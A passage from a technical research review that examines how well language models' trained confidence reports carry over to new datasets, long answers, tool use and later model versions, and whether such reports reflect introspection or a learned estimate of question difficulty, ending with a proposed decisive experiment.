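| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
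| LegalBench (new) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

Training on GSM8K alone cut GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on that dataset from 0.75 to 0.04. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC rose by only 0.05 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and its ECE fell by 0.03. Llama's calibration carried over much better to medicine and law.

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar sets is somewhat exaggerated because Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the high-agreement questions from the familiar test sets. This left GPT-4.1-mini with 21% accuracy on GSM8K and a lot of overconfidence for training to reduce. They used all of TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA, where the untrained model got 81% and 69% of the questions right.

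TruthfulQA is the only set where calibration got worse for both models. The results suggest that training made the models underconfident on this set, rather than that common misconceptions made them overconfident. Trained Llama answered 82% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.18. If all of that error were overconfidence, its average stated confidence would have to be 100%, so at least some of the error must be underconfidence. This would be expected if the models learned to lower their confidence on hard questions, where the training labels probably averaged only about a third. The untrained models usually stated about 90% confidence, which happened to be close to their accuracy of about 80% on this set.

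Training on one set at a time shows more clearly what carries over. Each cell below gives GPT-4.1-mini's ECE, followed by its AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 | 0.41, 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.05, 0.68 | 0.16, 0.61 | 0.04, 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.08, 0.62 | 0.04, 0.76 | 0.10, 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.20, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.63 | 0.08, 0.83 |

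Calibration improved in every case, and training on MMLU-Pro calibrated the model on TriviaQA better than training on TriviaQA did. But the largest AUROC gains all came on the set used for training, and training on GSM8K made the model worse at ranking its trivia answers by confidence. Much of the calibration gain therefore seems to be a general lowering of confidence, which the model can learn from any hard set. Knowing which answers to doubt depends more on the training material.

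Training on TriviaQA transferred worst to the other two datasets, probably because TriviaQA was the easiest and so had the highest confidence labels. It also unexpectedly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%. The labels were made from the original model, so they could not have described the model after this training.

Results from other methods are broadly similar. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning carried over from PopQA to two other sets of factual questions. Training on the agreement labels that Xi and colleagues tested, however, gave an ECE three to four times as high on unfamiliar datasets as on TriviaQA.

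### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also asked for confidence in a different way, by showing the model two questions and having it pick the one it was more likely to get right, then answer both. To train this skill, they paired questions with different agreement rates and labeled the one with the higher rate as the right choice.

After this training, GPT-4.1-mini picked the higher-agreement question in 72–74% of familiar pairs, up from 57–68%. On the unfamiliar sets, the figure rose by about seven percentage points. The model also got better at picking the question it went on to answer correctly, by about five points on both familiar and unfamiliar sets.

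Training a model to rate single answers did not reliably improve its ability to compare two questions, or vice versa. Transfer would be expected if the model used a single internal sense of confidence for both tasks, because it could compare two questions by rating each and choosing the higher value. On the unfamiliar sets, GPT-4.1-mini trained only to rate single answers became two points worse at picking the higher-agreement question. When trained only to compare, it rated single answers no better than before: its average ECE was unchanged and its AUROC fell by 0.02. Llama also showed no reliable transfer.

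Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines. The order of the replies may be part of the reason. In the rating task, the model gives its confidence after its answer, but in the comparison task it has to choose before answering either question. Learning to judge an answer it has already written might not enable the model to judge one in advance.

Training on both tasks together worked better. For GPT-4.1-mini, it lowered ECE on the three unfamiliar sets from 0.18–0.20 to 0.13–0.15 and raised AUROC by another 0.03, though the model was still worse calibrated on TruthfulQA than before any training. Llama's ECE fell to 0.05 on the medical questions and 0.03 on the legal ones but stayed at 0.18 on TruthfulQA. In the comparison task, Llama's share of correct picks on unfamiliar sets fell from 69% to 66%. Joint training also uses more examples, so some of the benefit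 may come from the extra data rather than the variety of tasks.

### New languages and new math problems

Zollo and colleagues tested their two-answer method on a wider range of shifts. The method doesn't train the model to state anything, but what the method learns about agreement on some questions also has to hold on others.

They ran eight tests across languages, using easy problems in eight languages from PolyMath, a multilingual math set. In one, they fitted the predictor on Romance languages and tested it on the rest. They also tested transfer between PolyMath and GSM8K (two tests) and among SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and WebQuestions (six tests). The table shows the average ECE, measured against correctness.

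| Source of confidence | New languages | New math set | New question set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Confidence stated on request | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Regression on ten-sample agreement rates | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.194 |
| Two-answer method on token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Two-answer method with a learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
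| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When the correction for token probabilities was fitted on one math set and tested on the other, it raised their ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. The same correction had achieved 0.045 on math when the fitting and test questions came from the same set. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between sets. Some of their models were much more accurate on one set than on the other. One of the small DeepSeek models, for instance, got 87% of GSM8K right but only 46% of PolyMath.

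The version with a learned score carried over better, but on a new math set it barely beat uncorrected token probabilities. Its advantage was clearest on new question sets, where the other methods that need only one reply did much worse.

Agreement among 100 samples was the best calibrated throughout, because it is measured anew on each question and doesn't depend on a learned relation that might not carry over. On math, its ECE was about a third of the learned score's. On the question-answering sets, the difference was small (0.141 against 0.157) because agreement predicts correctness poorly there. Repeated sampling at the time of use therefore protects against miscalibration on unfamiliar questions, but not when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

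Harder problems are a milder test of transfer when they resemble the training material. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned models on numerical confidence labels and found better calibration and accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder math problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). The models also began to write longer replies and check their work when their confidence was low, although no training example showed them doing so. This side effect is welcome, but it means confidence training can change how a model reaches its answers, while the labels describe how it answered before training.

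### Long answers

Most of these tests use answers only a few words long. In a longer answer, the model's confidence may vary from sentence to sentence. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The training labels came from fact-checking against web pages, not from agreement among the model's own answers, so the experiment provides evidence about transfer but not about training on agreement labels.

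The training data were descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about, and the tests used biographies and a long-answer version of PopQA. One version of the model had only supervised fine-tuning. Another also learned from pairs of replies with the same sentences, where one reply had the fact-checked confidence values and the other had random wrong ones. The table shows results for Llama when it rated fixed texts. ECE is calculated in a way that allows for partly correct sentences, and the correlation is the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy.

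| | Familiar topics | Biographies | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE, supervised only | 0.152 | 0.258 | 0.259 |
| ECE, with preference pairs | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.017 |
| ECE, agreement-based method (LUQ) | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.232 |
| Correlation, supervised only | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Correlation, with preference pairs | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Correlation, agreement-based method (LUQ) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

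After supervised training alone, the ranking of sentences carried over to new topics but the calibration did not. When the model learned from pairs, both carried over. Both methods took their positive examples from the same fact-checking, so the difference seems to come from how the model learned from them. Most training on agreement uses supervised fine-tuning, so its weak transfer may be due partly to that method rather than to the labels. The skill also carried over from long answers to short ones. On TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues' models performed nearly as well as a method trained specifically for short answers.

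### Tool use

Tests on AI agents would need to measure confidence about actions as well as facts. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, partly address this by training models to use software tools. In the training they study, the model writes a reply and then learns from a copy of itself that has extra help, such as a demonstration of the right solution. This help makes the copy confident, and the model learns that confidence without the knowledge behind it. They correct this by replacing the confidence with the share of the model's own attempts that succeed, an empirical-accuracy target.

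On tool use, this lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.321 to 0.228. Zhang and colleagues then tested the tool-trained model on chemistry questions, where its ECE was 0.358, compared with 0.599 with the ordinary version of the training. They describe this improvement as a skill that generalizes, but the model's stated confidence is still off by 36 points on average, which is too inaccurate for a chemist to use. The model also gives only one confidence per reply. An agent would need one for each step of a longer task, which they leave to future work.

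### When the model changes after labeling

Even a small change of settings can make a label inaccurate. In the ten-sample example, answer A has an agreement rate of 60% at temperature 1 but 78% at temperature 0.5. A model that learned the raw target would still state 60% in a product that runs at 0.5, even though it would give A 78% of the time. A corrected target should be less affected, because whether A is right doesn't depend on the temperature.

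Zollo and colleagues avoid the problem by defining agreement in advance as the rate at which answers drawn at temperature 0.7 match the answer the user would see. They draw that answer at 0.6, but the definition stays the same whatever setting the product uses.

A new system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before each conversation) could matter more. In the audit of OpenAI's models described earlier, step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on competition math. Corrected labels made without that reasoning would probably be much too low once the prompt asks for it.

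Further training can do damage by overwriting the model's skill at stating confidence, or by changing its knowledge while leaving that skill intact.

Indirect evidence of the first kind comes from models that had no confidence training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA before and after fine-tuning on other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning generally made the Brier score worse, in one case by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that one extra pass through the training data could noticeably change how well confidence scores flag bad outputs, and could even change which score was best.

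*The Illusion of Certainty* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B was trained first on tool use and then on chemistry. With success rates as labels in both stages, its ECE on chemistry was 0.126, compared with 0.513 for the ordinary method. The model had just been trained on chemistry with fresh labels, so the result shows that a model can learn calibrated confidence again after a change of subject. Zhang and colleagues say the method prevents "calibration forgetting", but testing the model on tool use after the chemistry training would show whether the earlier skill had survived.

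### Does confidence follow new knowledge?

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether learned confidence stays accurate as a model's knowledge changes. They used versions of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, saved at different points in their original training. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the early versions to state a confidence from 0 to 9, then attached it unchanged to later versions that had learned more. The training labels marked answers as right or wrong, so this too is evidence about learned confidence in general rather than about training on consistency.

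On an ordinary test, the adapter seemed to keep working well, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 on the later versions' TriviaQA answers. But Wang and colleagues also got 0.83 to 0.84 by taking the confidence an early version had stated in its own answers and copying it onto the later versions' answers without looking at them. This method can't follow new knowledge, but it scored well because questions that are easy for one version are mostly easy for the next.

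They therefore looked only at questions that one later version got right and another got wrong. If stated confidence reflects what the model knows, the version with the right answer should state more of it. Copied numbers are the same for both versions, so they do no better than chance. The table shows the share of such TriviaQA questions on which the right answer got the higher confidence, converted from the paper's scores. Questions that the model learned and questions that it forgot have equal weight.

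| Source of confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied from an early version | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adapter from early versions | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Early version judging the later answers | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Agreement, measured afresh | 65% | 63% | 68% |
| Adapter trained on the later versions | 69% | 67% | 69% |

The adapter trained on early versions beat chance, but this is weak evidence that it uses the later models' new knowledge. An early version without that knowledge judged the same answers about equally well, presumably because some answers look more plausible than others. Even an adapter trained on the later versions did only slightly better. On a second set of questions, from *Jeopardy!*, the early adapter did better, scoring 70–74% against 66–67% for agreement.

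These agreement figures come from the probabilities of the ten most likely answers rather than from random samples. Overall, agreement followed changes no better than a trained adapter did, but agreement needs no retraining when the model changes.

For Olmo 3 7B, an adapter trained on an early version of the model worked better on the finished model than the reverse. An adapter trained when the model was 10% of the way through its original training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, almost as high as the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model itself. The adapter from the finished model scored only 0.671 on the 10% version. Wang and colleagues suggest that an early model's signals tend to persist, while a later model has additional ones that the early model lacks. This is encouraging because developers only need to move adapters from earlier versions to later ones. Training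 on several versions at once also helped somewhat, most clearly for Marin 8B, whose AUROC on all questions rose from 0.783 to 0.834.

In one respect, the experiment was too easy a test of the adapter. Wang and colleagues attached it after the model had changed, so the later training could not overwrite it. If a developer trains a model to state its confidence and then keeps training the same weights, the further training could overwrite the skill, and the skill may also no longer fit the changed model.

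The obvious remedy is to measure again after each change. *Continual Calibration* (2026) tested a version of this on a related method in which a system gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time. Across eight fine-tuning sequences on Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral models, this guarantee broke down faster than accuracy did. Resetting the system's threshold on the current model, using some checked examples kept from each task, restored the guarantee.

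The same could work for stated confidence. With raw targets, a developer would need to sample the new model again and repeat the fine-tuning, but wouldn't need an answer key. With corrected targets, converting the stated numbers may be enough if the model still ranks its answers well. Checking about 100 answers at each confidence level would give the new accuracy with a standard error of roughly five percentage points. The same check would be worth doing before using the model on an unfamiliar subject.

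## Is the trained report introspection or a learned estimate of difficulty?

A trained model may reply "A, 60% confidence" to a question on which six of its ten sampled answers were A. The number matches the samples, but the model wrote it in a single reply without drawing any. Its activations may reflect that other answers were also likely. Or it may have learned that questions of this kind, such as those about the birth years of minor composers, usually have training labels near 60%.

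The difference between introspection and a learned estimate of difficulty matters when a model's knowledge doesn't fit the usual pattern, for example when it knows one minor composer very well. It also matters after the model changes, because an estimate based on the kind of question would stay the same even if the model's answers had become much less consistent.

### Accuracy, honesty and introspection

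A report is accurate if it matches the quantity it describes, here the agreement rate or the chance of being right. It is honest if it matches the model's own best estimate. If a model's activations encode a 60% chance that its answer is right, but it states 95% because training rewarded replies that sounded sure, the report is dishonest in this sense, even if the answer is correct. A report is introspective if the internal state it describes produced it. A model that states 60% because of the question's topic may be accurate and honest, but it isn't introspecting.

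*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if that state changes. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own text doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent the fact about itself internally before putting it into words.

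The last condition is the hardest to test. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model uses its activations for every task it performs. It uses them to label a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, training could produce a fixed rule that turns a wide spread of possible answers into a low percentage. The percentage would depend on the right internal state, but the model wouldn't need to represent itself as uncertain. Such a rule would be good enough for someone deciding whether to trust the number, so the more practical question is whether the number depends on the model's own uncertainty at all.

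### Three ways to arrive at 60%

The model may estimate difficulty from visible features of the question, such as its topic, the rarity of the names and the form of the answer. A second possibility is that it draws on an internal sign of uncertainty, such as how close competing answers came to being chosen. The third is self-simulation, in which the model works out what it would say on other attempts. For example, it might write down several candidate answers while reasoning and then report how well they agreed. A model could also do something like this internally, which would be hard to distinguish from the second possibility.

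Good calibration can't tell these apart. Let $F$ be whatever features the model uses and $s$ the true agreement rate. If the training works perfectly, the stated confidence is the average agreement rate given those features:

$$c = \mathbb{E}[s \mid F]$$

It follows that $\mathbb{E}[s \mid c] = c$ whatever $F$ contains. Suppose a model is asked about 200 minor composers, and its agreement rate is 90% on half of them and 30% on the rest. A model that uses only the topic would state 60% every time, while one with an internal signal that separates the two groups would state 90% or 30%. Both match the agreement rate on average, but only the second distinguishes between questions that look alike.

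Some earlier results are relevant but don't settle the question. Gemma learned nothing useful from shuffled labels, so real labels teach something that applies to new questions, but that could be how to estimate difficulty. Xi and colleagues' idea that models learn best what their activations encode fits either explanation, because activations encode difficulty too. The poor transfer between rating one answer and comparing two questions is weak evidence against a single internal sense of confidence that serves both tasks.

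### Can an outsider predict the model just as well?

If a model has privileged access to its own uncertainty, it should predict itself better than an equally informed outsider can. The outsider should see the same questions, answers and training labels, but have different weights. (With a copy of the model's weights, it could simply run the model.)

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. They found that each model predicted its own behavior better than another model trained on that same behavior. The advantage appeared mainly in simple settings and didn't carry over consistently to unfamiliar tasks. Singh and colleagues add that a model could have gained this advantage by internally simulating its own reply.

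A self-prediction advantage can also arise because two models differ in their training or in what they learn easily. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. In their tests of models' judgments about language, similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of how similarity matters. The researchers trained several models to describe in words what particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent. The table shows, out of 100, how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions, and how well they predicted activity when the models described whole activations, which weren't part of the training.

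| Model giving the description | Match with reference | Whole activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but closely related models did about as well as the 8B model. Models with activations of a different size did worse partly because they need an added layer to convert the 8B model's activations. Training that layer beforehand raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. In this experiment, the 8B model's access to its activations therefore seems to come from an internal format that it shares with closely related models.

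### Predicting whether an answer is right

Experiments on correctness are more closely related to confidence, and at first they suggest that models have little or no privileged access. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

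This comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have scored about as well as either model. When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it spot wrong answers regardless of which model produced them.

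Other experiments by Xiao and colleagues show how well one model can predict whether another's answers are correct after training on a record of past answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on graded replies from eight models and had it predict which new replies were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for versions trained only on replies from the model in question. The combined version was trained on eight times as many replies, but seven-eighths of them came from other models, so much of what it learned must apply to models in general. They conclude that reliable confidence comes from learning from such records rather than from introspection.

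Zollo and colleagues similarly found that their predictor did about as well with activations from Gemma 3 4B as with the model's own. With five answers per training question, its AUROC was 0.705 with Gemma's activations and 0.708 with the model's own.

This tie doesn't settle the question, because Gemma read the whole reply, including reasoning that may already have shown doubt. The comparison was also between two separate classifiers, so it doesn't show how a model trained to state its confidence produces the number. Agreement among 100 samples ranked answers far better than either classifier did, so both missed much of the information about the model's uncertainty. A different method might extract more of it from the model's own activations.

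### Questions on which models disagree

A tie can also occur when there is privileged access. Suppose two models both succeed or both fail on 80% of questions. If a classifier perfectly detected whether the second model knows an answer, its predictions of the first model's success would be 80% accurate, without any information about the first model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to remove this effect. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, some using its own activations at the end of the question and others using another model's.

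On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no clear advantage in predicting its success. Gemma's activations were the best outside source in seven of nine factual comparisons, and they often predicted another model's success about as well as that model's own activations did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

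On the factual questions, the model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. The advantage first appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, as would be expected if it came from the model retrieving facts from its memory. There was still no advantage on math.

The choice of questions puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because a probe that perfectly predicted the second model's success would be wrong on every question in this subset. The 5% difference is therefore good evidence that the activations contain information specific to the model, but it overstates how useful that information would be on ordinary questions. The math result is more convincing because the outside probes did just as well despite this disadvantage. However, the probes read the activations before the model started its calculations, and whether it will make a mistake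 partway through may not be determined by then.

### Labels that come from the model but don't require introspection

In some experiments, researchers compute a label from a model's activations, show the model labeled examples, and ask it to label new inputs. Success looks like introspection because the labels describe the model's internal state.

Singh and colleagues tested this with descriptions of good and bad actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". Classifiers that saw only the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them, matched or beat the model. The researchers then used labels that still came from the activations but no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

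Agreement rates carry the same risk because, although they describe the model's behavior, they may be predictable from the question. The simple arithmetic rule that matched semantic entropy is an example. A model could have learned such a rule from its confidence labels and reported its consistency accurately without introspecting.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid predictable targets by using open-ended tasks. A model might have to predict the seventh word of its own reply, or which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. They didn't let the model write out its reasoning while predicting, so that it couldn't simulate its answer in text. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models hadn't trained on the past behavior of the model they were predicting,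 so they weren't equally informed.

### What happens when researchers change the internal state?

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this by finding the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it while the model processed an unrelated prompt. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

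Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, two Anthropic models from 2025, detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They did so before writing anything that revealed the concept, so they can't have inferred it from their own text. This is better evidence of a causal link than any comparison with outsiders, although the models still usually failed.

Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by telling each model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had detected real injections fairly well, but they often reported an injection here too. They also failed to distinguish the prompt from a real injection when "manipulated through the text" was an available answer. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on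 Claude, so it isn't certain that the same explanation applies to it.

A crude signal that something is unusual could still be useful for stating confidence, because a model can lower its number without identifying the competing answers. But it would have to distinguish cases where several answers are about equally likely from other oddities, such as a strangely worded prompt.

### Learning to describe a learned preference

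Concept injection puts a model in an artificial situation, but another approach is to train a model to behave in a new way and then ask it to describe that behavior. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as how much a character cares about a washing machine's price or noise. The models could report those weights fairly accurately, and training on such reports made them more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Still, the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

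*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) examined how this ability develops. They trained Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 characters without training it to describe them. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them.

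Removing the added weights layer by layer showed that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this made them available to the model's existing machinery for describing things. Qwen3 14B, which couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training, became much better at it when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 layers.

They then tested whether the same parts of the network produced both the choice and the description. For 32 new characters, they trained one small set of added weights on top of the early checkpoint and another on top of the late one. They scored how much each part of those added weights contributed to making the choice and to giving the description. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. In the accurate models,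 the parts that mattered for one task could also reproduce much of the behavior on the other.

The distributions overlapped, so this method can't certify an individual model. Some accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that they might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. A model that states the right confidence because it recognizes a hard topic would also be a correct confabulator. Researchers could apply the same method to confidence training and check whether the parts of a model that cause it to alternate between answers A and B also lower its stated confidence in A.

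### Hedging has a control of its own

Ji and colleagues found that how much doubt a model expresses depends largely on one direction in its activations. They found this direction by taking the model's average activations for questions it answered with hedges and subtracting the average for questions it answered confidently. Adding the direction made the replies more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on two other question sets.

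This direction doesn't simply measure how much the answers vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on a set of web questions and 0.05 on PopQA. The last figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the model refused 43% of the PopQA questions and repeated refusals have low entropy.

Ji and colleagues then adjusted the direction to match each question's semantic entropy. The three correlations rose to 0.63, 0.69 and 0.34, and the average share of confidently wrong replies fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. So a model can express more or less doubt when something outside its normal processing sets the appropriate amount.

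Confidence training might teach a model to set this control by itself. The result would be something like introspection if the model learned to set it from an internal sign of uncertainty, and an estimate of difficulty if it learned to set it from the topic. Ji and colleagues didn't train their models on consistency labels, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Does good confidence require exploring the answers first?

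Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue for self-simulation. They gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model 270 questions and varied how much it could reason before answering. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning.

Accuracy rose too, from 41% to 63%, so part of the change might come from better answers. But on factual questions, more reasoning kept improving the confidence scores without improving accuracy. At about 220 tokens per question, the AUROC on those questions was 0.84, close to the 0.89 for semantic entropy from ten short answers. On math, it was only 0.73, compared with 0.86 for semantic entropy.

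Podolak and Verma also gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini and asked it to estimate the uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. Another model could therefore recover most of the useful information by reading the reasoning. Such a report isn't introspective by Lindsey's standard, because it draws on text that the model has already written.

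Their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to draw on goes too far. The experiment shows that an untrained model doesn't state such confidence when it answers immediately, but the model could still contain the information. Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted semantic entropy from a single short reply, and even from the question alone. Steyvers and colleagues' trained models also stated useful confidence directly after a short trivia answer. Written exploration can clearly help, but models can be trained to state useful confidence without it.

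### Do models act on their confidence?

If a model's stated confidence reflects an internal state that matters to its processing, that state should also affect what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models with no special confidence training. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer.

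GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions in the second round. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on the full set. The probability it had assigned to its first-round answer predicted whether it would decline. Its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, which the researchers measured as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled. So the decision depended on more than how hard a question usually was for the model.

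They also changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. The model declined 28.2% of questions without any push, 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence, and 66.5% when pushed the other way. To find the direction to push in, the researchers compared cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with cases in which it only slightly did. The direction therefore contains a tendency to answer or decline as well as any general signal of confidence, so the effect is partly built into the design.

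The results for stated confidence are more relevant here. In a separate prompt, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its first-round answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. In all four models, these ratings predicted which questions the model would later decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability and difficulty. The ratings were worse than answer probabilities at identifying errors, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence seems to contain some information about the model's later behavior that answer probability does not.

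Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in answer probability. Its activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of either. This is evidence against a pure estimate of the question's difficulty, at least for Gemma on multiple-choice questions. But an outside reader can also see the options and might make a similar judgment from them. The activations also predicted poorly whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59), so a sense of confidence that guides a model's behavior can still be a poor measure of how much the model knows.

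### Confidence labels that change the reasoning

Jang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to state its confidence on math problems, labeling each problem with the share of ten sampled answers that matched the answer key. They computed the loss only on the tokens stating the confidence, so the training never directly rewarded any particular way of reasoning. Even so, the share of replies in which the model checked its own work rose from under 1.5% to 20%. When it stated the lowest confidence, its replies were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average.

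Average reply length grew from 227 tokens to 289 with the real labels, but only to about 239 when the researchers assigned the labels at random, so practicing the format explains only part of the increase. The training seems to have linked the model's reasoning to something that predicts success.

The model states its confidence at the end of the reply, after the checking, so a low number there doesn't show that the model sensed its uncertainty and decided to check. The number could be low because the reply contains corrections and second thoughts, which an outside reader would notice too. Hard problems could also cause both the long replies and the low numbers. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove the checking passages from some replies and see whether the stated confidence rises. They could also change the internal signs of uncertainty before the model starts to reason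 and see whether it checks more.

### An experiment that could decide

The clearest test would be to change how consistently a trained model answers certain questions, without changing the questions themselves or giving it new confidence labels. If its stated confidence changes accordingly, that confidence depends on the model's own answers; otherwise, the model is probably estimating difficulty from the question.

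Suppose researchers start with a model trained on raw agreement rates and find 400 questions that it answers with A about 90% of the time. For a random 200, they train the model further on bare answers, half A and half B, until it gives A only 50% of the time. For the other 200, they use the same amount of training but keep A at 90%. They then measure the agreement rates again and ask the model how confident it is in A.

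Keeping the answer fixed matters because successive versions of a model often gave different answers in the earlier tests, so stated confidence could follow how plausible each answer looked. The change also has to be invisible to an outsider. Adding a helpful passage to the prompt would make the answers more consistent, but an outsider could see the passage and raise its estimate.

If the questions' wording and the answer A stay the same, the three explanations predict different changes in stated confidence.

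| Source of the stated confidence | Number given right after the answer | Number given after written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal sign of uncertainty | Falls by about 40 points | Falls by about 40 points |
| Visible difficulty | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Written self-simulation | Stays the same | Falls |

The further training might lower the model's confidence on every question, which is why the experiment needs the control group. If $\Delta c$ is the change in stated confidence and $\Delta s$ the change in agreement rate, the share of the change that the report follows is

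$$\beta = \frac{\Delta c_{\text{altered}} - \Delta c_{\text{control}}}{\Delta s_{\text{altered}} - \Delta s_{\text{control}}}$$

For example, agreement might fall by 40 points on the altered questions and by 2 on the controls, while stated confidence falls by 25 and 6. Then $\beta = 19/38 = 0.5$, so stated confidence falls half as much as agreement after subtracting the changes in the controls. If the change in stated confidence has a standard deviation of about 25 points across questions, 200 questions per group would give a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference, small enough to detect a 19-point effect easily.

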